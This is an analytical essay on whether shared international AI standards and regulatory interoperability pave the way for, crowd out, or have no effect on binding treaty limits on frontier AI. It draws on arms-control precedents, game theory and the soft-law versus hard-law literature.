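# Do shared AI standards lead to binding security rules or displace them?

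## Compatible rules and binding security obligations

Countries regulate artificial intelligence (AI) in different ways. *The Need for and Pathways to AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) surveys the major economies and finds a binding AI Act in the European Union, no comprehensive federal law in the United States, and a mix of ethical guidelines and technology-specific laws in China. A company that sells the same AI product in all three places has to meet three sets of requirements. Governments and standards bodies are trying to reduce that burden with tools from trade policy: common standards, documents that map one rulebook onto another, recognition of each other's certificates, and shared tests. This trade-style convergence makes national AI rules compatible without necessarily making them identical or stricter.

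Some researchers and officials also want an international agreement that limits the most dangerous AI. It would cover frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and bind states roughly as arms control treaties do. No such agreement exists yet. Its supporters disagree about trade-style convergence. Some regard it as groundwork for an agreement, others think it locks in weak rules and uses up diplomatic effort, and still others doubt that it matters much either way.

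### How countries make different rules compatible

When countries' rules differ, firms that trade must pay to find out what each country requires, adapt their production, and prove to each set of authorities that they have complied, according to *Why does international regulatory co-operation matter and what is it?*, a guide from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, regulators co-operate to cut these costs while respecting each other's different aims.

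Harmonisation, the most thorough remedy, turns two differing standards into one. Equivalence keeps both standards but treats them as the same, on the theory that they produce similar results. These definitions come from the *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001), which TACD, a transatlantic consumer group, wrote for trade negotiators and their critics.

Mutual recognition is a looser term that covers two arrangements, which Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016) distinguish in *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*. Under mutual recognition of rules, one country admits a product because it meets another country's rules. They found only two examples, the EU's internal market and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand. The much more limited arrangement, a mutual recognition agreement, lets a laboratory in the exporting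 country certify a product against the importing country's rules, so that nobody has to test it twice. The importing country keeps all its safety objectives. Even these agreements have proved hard to implement. The United States and the EU agreed on six sectors in 1998, but Correia de Brito and colleagues found only two of the six working, with about a fifth of the expected trade.

New Zealand's business ministry (MBIE) suggests in *Mutual recognition* that mutual recognition can be a building block towards harmonisation. But harmonisation ends in a single shared rule, which can be weak.

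A crosswalk is the weakest form of compatibility because it changes no rules. It maps the requirements of one rulebook or standard onto those of another, so that a firm can see which of its existing paperwork it can reuse. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps a list of crosswalks to its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Bodies in Singapore, Japan and South Korea have contributed to the list. According to NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, a listing does not imply that NIST endorses the other text or that one text fully covers the other.

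Microsoft supplied the crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001, an international management-system standard, which covers how an organisation runs its processes rather than what its product may do. The crosswalk uses the standard's final draft. One line of the crosswalk, shortened, reads:

| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | ISO/IEC 42001, final draft |
|---|---|
| Manage 1.1: the organisation determines whether the system achieves its purposes and "whether its development or deployment should proceed" | B.9.2 and B.9.3, on processes and objectives for responsible use; B.9.4, on intended use; B.6.1.3, on design and development processes; B.6.2.4, on verification and validation |

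This line comes closer than any other in the NIST crosswalk to a decision to stop, but the organisation makes that decision, and neither column contains an answer to it. Measure 2.6 sounds stricter because it calls for evidence that a system is safe and that its remaining risk does not exceed "the risk tolerance", but under Map 1.5 the organisation sets that tolerance itself. Manage 1.3 also lists "accepting" as a possible response to a high-priority risk. The word "verification" can mislead readers from arms control, because in B.6.2.4 it refers to a developer testing its own system, while in a treaty it means checking, without relying on a party's word, that the party keeps its commitments.

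### What a binding security obligation contains

A binding security obligation is a legal duty on states to limit or prevent a dangerous activity, with a way to check compliance and respond to breaches. The Chemical Weapons Convention has all of these parts, and its text contrasts with the crosswalk.

Under *Article I* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, each member state "undertakes never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons. It also promises to destroy its existing weapons and production facilities, including any under its jurisdiction or control. It may not assist or encourage anyone else to do what the treaty forbids, so it can't get around the ban by leaving the work to a company or a neighbouring state.

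A company could follow Manage 1.1 carefully and still decide to build a dangerous system, writing down its reasons. By contrast, a state that has joined the convention has already renounced chemical weapons, and that commitment binds later governments whatever their own view of the risks and benefits.

A promise of that kind needs checking. UNIDIR's *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes elaborate fact-finding procedures, with separate duties for the organs of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The conference of member states decides what happens after a breach. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XII*, it may suspend a state's rights and privileges if the state ignores a request to put things right. It may recommend collective measures where the damage is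 serious, and it must take especially grave cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council.

A binding obligation can go a long time without much enforcement. The Chemical Weapons Convention was 24 years old when its conference took up sanctions against Syria in April 2021, and its members had never before invoked the sanctions article, according to the disarmament website The Trench. Still, Syria had made a definite promise, and the conference had the authority to respond to a breach. A crosswalk between AI frameworks creates no such promise and gives no body the authority to respond.

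Compatible rules and binding security obligations are better distinguished by what the parties have to give up than by legal force. Trade-style convergence can rest on soft law (written commitments that are not legally binding), but some of it is hard law, which *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) describes as precise, legally binding obligations with suitable powers for a third party. For example, mutual recognition agreements can legally bind governments to accept a laboratory's certificate.

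### Lower costs and restraint

*Coordination and collaboration* (1982), by the political scientist Arthur Stein, draws the underlying distinction. States that only need to avoid a clash can coordinate, and the resulting arrangement is self-enforcing. States that would each gain by breaking a shared agreement have to collaborate, which requires ways to watch for cheating and secure compliance.

Suppose two states must choose between testing standards X and Y. State A prefers X and state B prefers Y, but each mostly wants to match the other. If both use X, A gets 3 and B gets 2. If both use Y, A gets 2 and B gets 3. If they choose different standards, both get 0. They may argue for years about which to choose, but once both have settled on X, B would fall from 2 to 0 by switching alone, so no inspections are needed to keep it from switching.

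Now suppose two states must each choose between holding back a dangerous technology and pressing ahead with it. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both press ahead, each gets 1. If only one presses ahead, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Pressing ahead gives a state more whatever the other does (4 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so both press ahead and get 1 each, although both would prefer 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and signing a treaty does not by itself change what each state gains by pressing ahead.

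Inspection can change these incentives if the other state would respond to a breach. Let *p* be the chance that inspectors catch a cheat early enough for the other state to resume its own programme, which returns both states to 1. On average, cheating is then worth 4(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 4 − 3*p*. Honest restraint is worth 3, so it is the better choice once *p* is above one third. If the other state would do nothing about a breach, the cheat keeps its 4 however good the inspectors are, so a security obligation needs both verification and a response.

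Repeated dealings can sometimes produce restraint without any of these mechanisms, but Stein thought the conditions for this are rare in international politics, because the stakes are so high that fear of exploitation drives states to defect first.

Most arguments for compatible AI rules start from costs. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, the Montreal AI centre CEIMIA warns of uncertainty for firms and high barriers for small companies, and recommends faster work on crosswalks and audits whose results firms can use in other countries. Faveri and colleagues cite an estimate from the Asia-Pacific trade forum APEC that compatible frameworks could raise cross-border AI services by 11 to 44% a year. Safety also comes into these arguments. In *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance*, Chin, Raho and colleagues (2025) describe legal compatibility as a "third way" between fragmentation and harmonisation,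 and recommend both a global benchmark for AI safety and security and planning for catastrophic risks.

The two kinds of problem overlap in practice. In *International "Standards" and International Governance*, Abbott and Snidal find standards at work in both prisoner's dilemmas, such as pollution, and coordination problems, such as compatible technology. Security treaties also involve a lot of bargaining over terms before anyone can cheat on them. The payoffs for frontier AI can change too. If governments came to believe that an uncontrolled model would harm the country that built it as badly as any other, the reward for pressing ahead alone might drop from 4 to below 3. Each state would then hold back as long as it trusted the other to do the same. The politics are uncertain in large part because it is unclear whether governments believe this about AI.

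### Three answers and what each predicts

Trade-style convergence is already under way, so estimating its effect requires a comparison with a world without it. The effect is the chance that states adopt a binding security obligation on frontier AI by some date with convergence, minus the chance that they would have adopted one by the same date without it, assuming the same rivalry, accidents and technical progress. This difference can be positive, negative or zero.

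A positive difference means that convergence makes binding rules more likely or brings them about sooner. A negative difference means that convergence crowds out this stronger form of governance, making it less likely or delaying it. A difference of zero means that convergence and binding rules are largely unrelated, and that other factors determine when states accept limits.

Whether shared standards displace binding rules depends largely on what officials would otherwise have done with their time. Writing AI crosswalks takes time away from a treaty if the people who write them would otherwise have been negotiating one, but not if they would have been writing crosswalks for medical devices. The treaty must also have depth, meaning that it makes states do what they would not have done without it. Otherwise, a treaty that only repeats an existing standard would count as evidence for the preparation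 view.

Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard Vs. Soft Law*, criticized legal scholars for treating soft and hard law almost entirely as alternatives or complements and neglecting cases where states use one against the other. Shaffer and Pollack (2011) found such cases in security disputes over nuclear weapons and humanitarian intervention, where soft-law declarations undermined long-standing legal norms. This is evidence that soft law can crowd out hard law in security affairs, but in both disputes the hard law came first. Frontier AI has no treaty to undermine, so the crowding-out view also depends on the claim that soft rules can keep states from writing one.

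If convergence helps produce binding rules, there should be evidence of it. Negotiators would take definitions or test methods from earlier standards, and talks would move fastest on the points where such material existed. Laboratories that had run the shared tests would later serve as inspectors or advisers. Among fields that were similarly dangerous and contested, those with more convergence should reach binding limits sooner. Framework conventions, which set general aims first and leave specific duties to later agreements, are one place to look for this evidence.

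If shared standards crowd out binding rules, officials and companies should cite the existing standards as a reason to wait when someone proposes binding limits. Ministries would move their few experts from treaty work to standards work, and opponents of a treaty would be among the strongest supporters of convergence. Attempts to tighten an early standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 would fail because firms had already built their procedures around it. Comparable fields with more convergence would tend to adopt binding limits later or adopt less demanding ones.

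The no-effect view predicts that shared standards should not help a researcher estimate when a treaty was reached, after accounting for relations between the rival powers and whether a crisis had frightened them. Some fields should have binding limits with hardly any shared standards, while others should have many standards and no binding limits. Treaty wording borrowed from a standard would not refute this view, because negotiators may copy a convenient definition that they could have written themselves in a week.

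The sequence of events is poor evidence for any of the three. Suppose there are 20 dangerous technologies, and 10 of them alarm governments. Governments write shared standards for 8 of those 10. For reasons unrelated to the standards, they also agree on treaties for half, covering 4 of the 8 with standards and 1 of the 2 without. For the 10 technologies that do not alarm them, they write 2 standards and no treaties. In total, 4 of the 10 technologies with standards have treaties, compared with 1 of the 10 without. Standards have no effect on treaties in this example, but they appear to quadruple the chance of one because alarm makes governments more likely to adopt both.

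The prospect of a treaty can also lead to a standard, because firms that expect a treaty have a reason to write a standard first, in the hope of shaping the treaty's terms. Even when a treaty follows a standard ten years later, the standard may have delayed it. If no treaty follows, that doesn't show that the standard displaced one, since rivalry alone may have been enough to block it.

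## The case that shared standards prepare binding rules

According to *Pathways to international cooperation* (Abbott and Snidal, 2009), states more often reach close cooperation through intermediate steps, such as non-binding declarations, vague commitments and agreements among a few countries, than in a single jump. Some people who want binding limits on frontier AI see shared standards as one of these steps. They think a crosswalk restrains nobody, but that writing one makes governments better able, and perhaps more willing, to agree on binding limits later.

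### Why states choose soft law first

Abbott and Snidal's earlier work on hard and soft law explains why governments would adopt soft law first. They treat hard law's features of precision, binding force and third-party powers as matters of degree. Shaffer and Pollack, who use this scheme, point out that an agreement counts as soft if it is weak in any one of these respects. A binding treaty with vague terms is therefore soft, and so is a detailed testing standard that nobody has to follow. To become hard law, the treaty would need more precise terms and the standard would need legal force.

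Hard law binds governments, so they bargain over it fiercely and at length, and they find it difficult to change afterwards. Abbott and Snidal expect governments to prefer softer agreements when there are many parties, the facts are uncertain, ratification at home looks difficult, the issue is politically charged, or the gains fall unevenly. All of this is true of frontier AI. But they also expect states to want hard law where cooperation would bring large benefits and cheating would be tempting and harmful, which is true of frontier AI as well. It is not surprising that ministers respond to campaigners' calls for a treaty with declarations.

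Much of the argument in *Pathways* concerns uncertainty. A government may not know how serious a problem is, what the other parties can do, or how people at home and abroad will react. A limited commitment lets it agree only to what it is sure of, then learn more before deciding whether to go further. Suppose a government thinks there is an even chance that advanced models threaten it. A binding limit would be worth 4 to it if they do and −6 if they don't. Signing now is worth −1 on average, so it refuses. A soft agreement to pool test results would leave it 0.5 worse off but show whether the threat is real. The government could then sign only if it is, which makes starting with the soft agreement worth 1.5 on average (half of 4, less 0.5). Half the time, the soft agreement leads to a treaty that the government would have rejected at first.

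The result depends on the numbers. If the government expects its rival to cheat, so that a binding limit would leave it worse off by 2 even when the threat is real, it won't sign regardless of the test results. If the danger arrives while governments are still learning, and the treaty's value drops from 4 to 0.5, the soft agreement is no longer worthwhile.

Abbott and Snidal describe three routes to deeper cooperation, which states can combine. States can add detail to a framework convention, add members to an agreement among a few states, or move from a non-binding instrument to binding commitments. They don't think soft (non-binding) law inevitably becomes binding. Abbott and Snidal wrote, in a passage that Shaffer and Pollack quote, that soft law is sometimes a step toward binding law, but "often it is preferable on its own terms".

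### How standards could turn into duties

A treaty that limits frontier AI has to define what it limits. In *Standards for AI Governance*, an early statement of the case, Cihon (2019) argued that competitors who share a standard can use it as a framework for further agreement. Cihon cited nuclear test bans and ozone protection as precedents. In both, a first agreement on matters such as definitions or measurement contributed to later agreements with enforcement.

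Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is a good example of a shared measure. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk". President Biden's 2023 order, which President Trump later revoked, required developers to report on models above 10²⁶. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals for treaties and other agreements and found that most of them also use a compute threshold, with the domestic laws as a precedent. The measure has therefore spread from domestic rules to draft treaties, much as incrementalists would predict.

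The proposals use the same unit as Biden's order but not the same threshold. Their lowest thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, and the strictest would cover models that used a hundred-thousandth of the compute specified in the order. A common unit helps negotiators word a rule, but they still have to agree on the threshold, which determines who has to stop.

Standards work also brings together the people a treaty would need. Some legal scholars hold that states form their interests partly through contact and persuasion. They expect peer review and exchanges of good practice to build trust, and they think non-binding standards can become binding once consensus grows. There is some evidence for this in business regulation. Shaffer and Pollack report that John Braithwaite and Peter Drahos studied thirteen areas of business regulation and found that copying regulatory models helped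 spread rules in every one, often through communities of like-minded experts.

In AI, the obvious candidates for such a community are the AI safety institutes, government bodies whose technical staff study and test advanced models. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) recommends them for standards work because they combine in-house expertise with government backing and can bring the national AI industry together. Scholefield and colleagues would go much further and let a network of these institutes pause the development of a model whose risks are unacceptable. Only a legislature or a treaty can give the institutes that authority. Technical work can give them the skill to judge a model, although the UK institute said in 2024 that its evaluations could not certify a system as safe.

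Companies could press for binding rules. A firm that has paid to meet a demanding standard may lose business to rivals that haven't, so it has a reason to lobby for a law that makes them pay too. Certification under ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, could cost more than $100,000 per facility, according to Cihon, and there were over 360,000 certifications in 2017. But these firms were buying a good reputation with regulators, and a certificate no longer sets a firm apart if every firm must hold one. Cihon also concedes that ISO 14001 has not solved the larger environmental problems.

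The lobbying argument depends on many firms having adopted a standard at real expense. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, who said that adoption was generally low, though some firms had begun to use ISO/IEC 42001. A compliant firm wants the law to impose the standard it already meets, but a law imposing ISO/IEC 42001 would put no limit on what a model may do.

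Shared standards can also speed up negotiations when a crisis or a change of government suddenly makes limits possible, because negotiators already have a finished text. Cihon suggested that a future AI agency could take over existing standards, and noted that the international treaty on safety at sea already refers to ISO product standards. In a shorter piece from United Nations University, *Using International Standards as an Agile Tool for Governance*, Cihon recalled that the OECD's data privacy principles waited nearly 40 years for "substantive teeth", which they got only after the EU reacted to Edward Snowden's disclosures about surveillance. This example supports an incremental approach in that the text was ready when the opportunity came, although it had done little to create that opportunity.

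A standard can also go out of date before governments make it binding. ISO and IEC typically revise a standard every five years, whereas some researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues want compute thresholds revised as often as every couple of months. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that the traditional standards bodies should leave the newest technical problems to more agile partners and concentrate on well-established, "trailing-edge" issues. If the bodies follow this advice, the standards ready for governments to adopt will deal with problems that governments already understand and may not cover the most dangerous new models.

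### Who expects standards to lead to treaties

Cihon came close to making the full argument in 2019, with reservations. Cihon wrote that standards were "a first step" that could build trust among states and laboratories, but that malicious actors could ignore voluntary ones and market forces alone would not produce safety standards for basic research. Cihon did find one case of the United States and China working together. Both had wanted to lead the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, and they settled on an American secretariat, a US employee of the Chinese company Huawei as chair, and a first meeting in Beijing. Neither country had to give up a capability, so the case shows coordination rather than restraint.

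A more direct version of this argument appeared in July 2026, when the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, proposed a global compact on extreme AI risks. Greminger (2026) said in a launch speech that the compact would rest on shared definitions of those risks, minimum safeguards and collective responses. The reasoning was that "convergence in threat perceptions can lead to a convergence of responses", even among strategic rivals. The aim is to have a framework before a major crisis compels action, according to *The essential convergence* (2026), a notice from GCSP, the Geneva security-policy centre that hosted the launch.

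GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* gives the evidence for convergence. China and the United Arab Emirates have published frameworks for frontier risks, Brazil and South Korea have passed laws, and the US Congress and a dozen state legislatures are debating thresholds and reporting rules. In May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. The two powers do agree about this danger, but neither loses ground to the other by keeping models from terrorists, so their agreement is little evidence of whether either would limit its own models. Greminger's examples of recent treaties, on cybercrime and the oceans, have a similar limitation. They show that divided states can still conclude agreements, but neither treaty requires a great power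 to hold back a technology that its main rival is racing to build.

The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) is less definite about whether one step leads to another. Its roadmap lists a global framework for evaluating frontier models and a mechanism for regulatory interoperability as separate outcomes of one multi-year process, and it promises to preserve national sovereignty.

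Other proposals give standards a large role but put the international agreement first. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) would extend a system of standards, licences and liability to the global level. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, want states to adopt a framework convention quickly, together with a protocol on public safety that sorts AI systems into four tiers:

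| Risk to global public safety | What the protocol would require |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No common restrictions |
| Manageable | A licence, which national authorities could issue under common global standards |
| Tolerable | Development only in a joint international laboratory |
| Unacceptable | No development anywhere until adequate safeguards exist |

Existing work on standards could help with the licences, but much less with the joint laboratory or the ban, which would restrain states most. Cass-Beggs and colleagues expect gradual improvement and think the network of safety institutes could help build consensus. But the improvement would come mostly after states had signed, and an agency under the protocol would set the standards.

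Many supporters of AI standards make the more modest claim that standards are useful whether or not a treaty follows. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* notes that voluntary standards can become binding when policymakers refer to them in regulation, which a government can do on its own. The paper suggests that the United States and China could agree on standards that build trust, such as plans for responding to incidents. It leaves safety thresholds for frontier models to a group of like-minded states that signed a declaration in Seoul in 2024, a group that does not include China.

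Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Past Successes and Failures to Guide AI Interoperability*, recommend settling definitions and measurements early because incompatible systems are costly to reconcile later. They draw on the telegraph convention of 1865, which twenty nations agreed on while the network was still growing. It worked for decades, until Britain cut Germany's undersea cables in the First World War. They conclude that AI arrangements should rely on verification and assume that trust will break down. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws*, propose a machine-readable label that lists an AI system's bias, energy use and data sources. Each jurisdiction would keep its own legal thresholds, with standards "complementing law, never replacing it". They cite as precedent the EU's data protection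 law, which set duties that an information-security standard then helped firms carry out. These uses of standards don't depend on a treaty, so their usefulness is not evidence that a treaty is coming.

### Whether easier drafting would change minds

A government may have no binding duty because it can't yet write a workable one, or because it doesn't want one. Let *B* be what a government expects to gain from a treaty, minus what it gives up, and let *W* be the effort of working out the text, measured on the same scale. The government signs if *B* is greater than *W*. If *B* is 2 and *W* is 3, it won't sign, but it will if shared standards lower *W* to 1. If *B* is −5, it will refuse even if shared standards lower *W* to 0.

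Common definitions and ready drafts only reduce *W*. Learning, expert advice and lobbying by compliant firms can change *B*, so the incrementalist case depends on them where governments are unwilling rather than unprepared. But they can also lower *B*. A government might learn from shared tests that its own models are well ahead, or more useful to its army than it had thought. While nobody knows who would gain from a cap on compute, a wide range of caps may seem tolerable to everyone. Once governments know, the leading country has reason to oppose a cap that would end its lead, and the others have reason to oppose one that would preserve it.

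Shaffer and Pollack expect soft and hard law to build on each other mainly where powerful states agree and disagree little about who bears the burdens. Several of their examples come from cooperation between the United States and the EU. The United States and China matter most on frontier AI, and they are rivals in the technology.

The legal scholar Andrew Guzman, whom Shaffer and Pollack cite, thinks that states choose soft law to limit the damage to their reputation if they later break it. A government with that motive would not accept a binding rule just because a committee had improved the wording. *International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) does describe how soft law can affect states that never consented to it. An international tribunal's interpretation of a binding rule is not itself binding, but it affects every state under that rule. This cannot happen for frontier AI because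 there is no binding rule to interpret.

Compute thresholds are the closest thing so far to a test of the argument. They are among the easiest limits to write because compute is a physical resource that officials can detect and count, and by 2024 both the EU and the United States had used them in their own rules. By December 2026, no group of states had made one a binding international limit. That is a short time in diplomacy, and governments may be waiting for a reliable way to verify compute use, so incrementalists could still be right. Their case would be much stronger if they could point to a government that refused a limit, joined the work on standards, and later accepted the limit even though its rivals and the danger looked much the same as before.

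## The case that shared standards crowd binding rules out

A finished standard helps treaty negotiators only if governments still want a treaty. People who think shared standards crowd out binding rules expect the standards to weaken that desire or make it harder for governments to act on it. They can accept most of what incrementalists say about definitions and expertise, but disagree about what voters, companies and officials do once a weak standard exists.

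### How a standard could displace a treaty

One way shared standards could displace binding rules is by reducing public pressure for them. Few voters can tell a management-system standard from a limit on what a model may do, but they notice summits and new institutes, and may conclude that somebody is dealing with the problem. Suppose a government will accept binding limits only if at least 60% of voters press for them, and 65% do. If news of an agreed standard satisfies one in ten of those voters, the figure drops to 58.5% and the government won't accept the limits. The same proportional loss would make no difference if 90% or 40% of voters had been pressing. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the White House's voluntary pact leaves AI companies free to define their own oversight, but such a pact could still reassure voters. Work on standards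 could also increase public pressure, since shared tests that reveal dangerous abilities may alarm people who had never thought about them.

Shared standards can also displace binding rules through baseline lock-in, in which an early, weak standard persists because changing it has become costly. Suppose a strict rule would bring benefits of 10 and cost firms 6, while a weak standard would bring 5 and cost 2. A government starting from nothing should choose the strict rule, which has a net benefit of 4 rather than 3. Once firms have paid for the weak standard, however, moving to the strict rule adds benefits of 5 but costs another 6, so the government keeps the weak standard. If firms can reuse their existing procedures and save the 2 they spent, the move costs only 4 and is worth making. Lock-in therefore depends a lot on whether firms can reuse their early work. It is worse where compatibility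 matters, because a state that tightens its rules alone loses the benefits of matching everyone else's.

Shared standards and treaties also compete for expert staff and summit time. A foreign ministry may have a handful of people who understand frontier models, and a leaders' summit may have room for one decision about AI. If the staff and the decision both go to testing standards, a treaty has to wait. More hiring would solve the staffing problem, but summit time would still be limited.

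Opponents of binding rules can also use standards work to stall them. A government that dislikes a proposed limit can suggest that the experts finish their work first instead of refusing it. The best forum for this is an empty institution, a body whose mandate excludes making or carrying out policy. The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov has studied several in environmental politics. An empty institution becomes a decoy when governments use it to deflect pressure for binding rules. But opponents strong enough to block a treaty openly would do so without a decoy. The decoy matters only if the prospect of losing votes or allies over an open refusal would have changed their minds.

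People often conflate these mechanisms, but they have different remedies. An expiry date on each standard would loosen lock-in, for example, but voters would be just as reassured and opponents would still have their forum. Only the use of a decoy requires anyone to want the treaty to fail. The other mechanisms could operate even if everyone in a ministry wanted a treaty.

### Why good compliance can be misleading

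States mostly keep their agreements. In the 1990s, scholars including Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes concluded that enforcement had little to do with this. They attributed most violations to vague texts, states' limited capacity, and social or economic change, and recommended help and consultation rather than punishment. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom agreed that states mostly comply but thought these scholars had drawn the wrong lesson from it.

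They explained the mistake with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals by 75% has done any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts the mistakes, and finds few in either. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras may have switched to easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler. States likewise choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect everybody to break.

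A treaty's depth, or how far it changes what states do, corresponds to musical difficulty. In a prisoner's dilemma, a deeper treaty can be worth more to everyone but harder to keep. Suppose two states can agree to cut a dangerous activity by 10%, 30% or 60%. The table shows each state's payoff per round, with no agreement worth 0.

| Cut | Each state, if both comply | A state that cheats alone | The state it cheats | Extra gain from cheating |
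|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| 30% | 5 | 12 | −8 | 7 |
| 60% | 8 | 30 | −24 | 22 |

Suppose also that a state can respond to a breach by suspending the agreement for some number of rounds, during which both states get 0. Under the 10% cut, a state that cheats gains 1 and then loses 2 in the first round of suspension, so one round is enough to deter it. Deterrence takes two rounds under the 30% cut (a loss of 10 against a gain of 7) and three under the 60% cut (a loss of 24 against a gain of 22).

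If neither state can keep up a suspension for more than one round, perhaps because its own companies suffer too, only the 10% cut will hold. Both states sign it and comply. There are no violations to count, although each state gets 2 a round when it could have had 8.

Downs and colleagues found a similar result in a model where tariffs start at 100%. A treaty to cut them by 5% held if a breach led to two periods of punishment. Even the threat of permanent punishment could not support a cut of more than 37.19%.

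The historical cases that Downs and colleagues use are less clear-cut. SALT II, an arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%, so neither side had much reason to cheat. Many scholars had treated the Mediterranean Plan, a regional scheme against pollution, as an example of a community of experts bringing governments together. According to Downs and colleagues, the governments reached consensus by dropping any meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution then increased.

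Oil tankers are a better example for supporters of technical standards. From 1954 to 1978 governments tried to limit how much oil tankers discharged at sea, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 they switched to requiring separate ballast tanks. These were expensive and took up cargo space, yet compliance was almost perfect. Equipment was easier to check than discharges, but Downs and colleagues also stress the penalty. Port authorities could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. A shared test for AI models might help in the same way if failing it had a comparable consequence.

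Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, found a correlation of 0.74 between depth and enforcement in a set of environmental agreements, where 1 would be a perfect match. This fits the theory, but governments that care a great deal about a problem may simply want both. In the same article, Downs used data from 21 environmental agreements to question many incrementalists' expectation that discussion and shared information reliably move states towards deeper cooperation.

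One exception is the START treaty, which cut strategic nuclear warheads by 40% with little provision for enforcement, though the Soviet collapse makes it hard to say what would have happened without the treaty. Downs and colleagues also concede that new technology, changing prices, domestic politics and ideas have produced more cooperation than all enforcement and dispute resolution combined. They emphasised enforcement partly because policymakers know more about how to use it.

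None of this shows that a shallow agreement prevents a deep one. Downs and colleagues accept that cooperation may begin with agreements that need little enforcement. Downs expects young institutions to start with coordination, because mistrust is highest then. Their argument leads to crowding out only if governments misread their early success. Governments would see widespread compliance with AI standards, decide that cooperation works without penalties, and put off building any means of responding to a breach. When they later needed a deep agreement, they would have experience only with agreements that need little enforcement.

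### When powerful states disagree

A prisoner's dilemma offers only one way to cooperate, whereas real states choose among many possible agreements. Shaffer and Pollack therefore focus more on bargaining. They draw on the political scientist James Fearon, who describes cooperation as a bargain over terms followed by a problem of enforcement. The longer a rule is likely to last, the more a state gains by holding out for terms that suit it. Soft law makes it easier to agree on terms but weakens enforcement.

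Voluntary standards are easier to negotiate partly because little depends on them, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to turn them into binding law. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which writes international food standards, lost some of this advantage once its standards could influence binding disputes at the World Trade Organization. Governments began to negotiate with those disputes in mind, and Shaffer and Pollack found that talks about genetically modified food became more contentious and less deliberative. If governments expect an AI testing standard to supply the threshold for a future treaty, they may fight over the standard as hard as they would over the treaty.

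Shaffer and Pollack found states using soft law against hard law in trade as well as in security. In a dispute over films and television, the EU and its allies wanted to protect national culture from the WTO's rules on open markets. European governments adopted a declaration on cultural diversity in 2000, and UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, adopted a global one in 2001. In 2005, 148 countries signed a binding convention, which only the United States and Israel opposed. Its procedure for disputes was voluntary. Soft law did lead to hard law among states that wanted it, but the purpose of the soft law was to weaken the WTO's binding rules.

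The history of the precautionary principle is closer to what critics of AI standards fear. The principle holds that states shouldn't wait for full scientific certainty before acting against serious harm. Environmental groups had promoted it through non-binding declarations since the 1980s, hoping it would become binding law. The United States opposed its recognition in trade disputes, and WTO panels declined to decide whether it had become binding. Shaffer and Pollack think these rulings may have slowed the principle's development.

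So trade rules can hold back a safety norm, but these rules were binding law, applied by panels that could rule against a government. A binding trade agreement might have a similar effect if it stopped governments from adding safety requirements to a shared AI standard. A crosswalk is not binding, so it could displace a treaty only through politics.

Shaffer and Pollack also suspect that other scholars overstate how helpful soft law is by choosing too many cases in which the United States and the EU agreed. Agreements on ozone and foreign bribery both began as soft law and became binding after EU members were convinced that they should be. Such cases make it hard to tell how much the soft law helped convince them.

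### What the treaty campaigners propose

Some campaigners want governments to go straight to binding limits. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argues for prohibiting AI that is fully autonomous and vastly more capable than humans. Miotti runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for this ban. The Trump administration had set up voluntary pre-release reviews of AI models, but Miotti writes that such evaluations, like export controls, "fall far short" of what the danger requires.

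Under Miotti's proposal, the United States would ban the development of superintelligence at home and work with other countries on an international ban that each country would verify. Members would use export controls, sanctions or cooperation between intelligence services against anyone who broke the ban. Miotti thinks inspectors could detect violations because nearly all the most advanced chips come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, which depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. The largest data centres also use as much power as small cities and show up in satellite images. But better algorithms and smaller chips could make superintelligence projects impossible to monitor within a few years, so on this view a decade of preparatory work on standards might use up the time in which a ban could be verified.

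The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, organised an open letter with a similar demand. According to the Marketing AI Institute, the letter called for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely.

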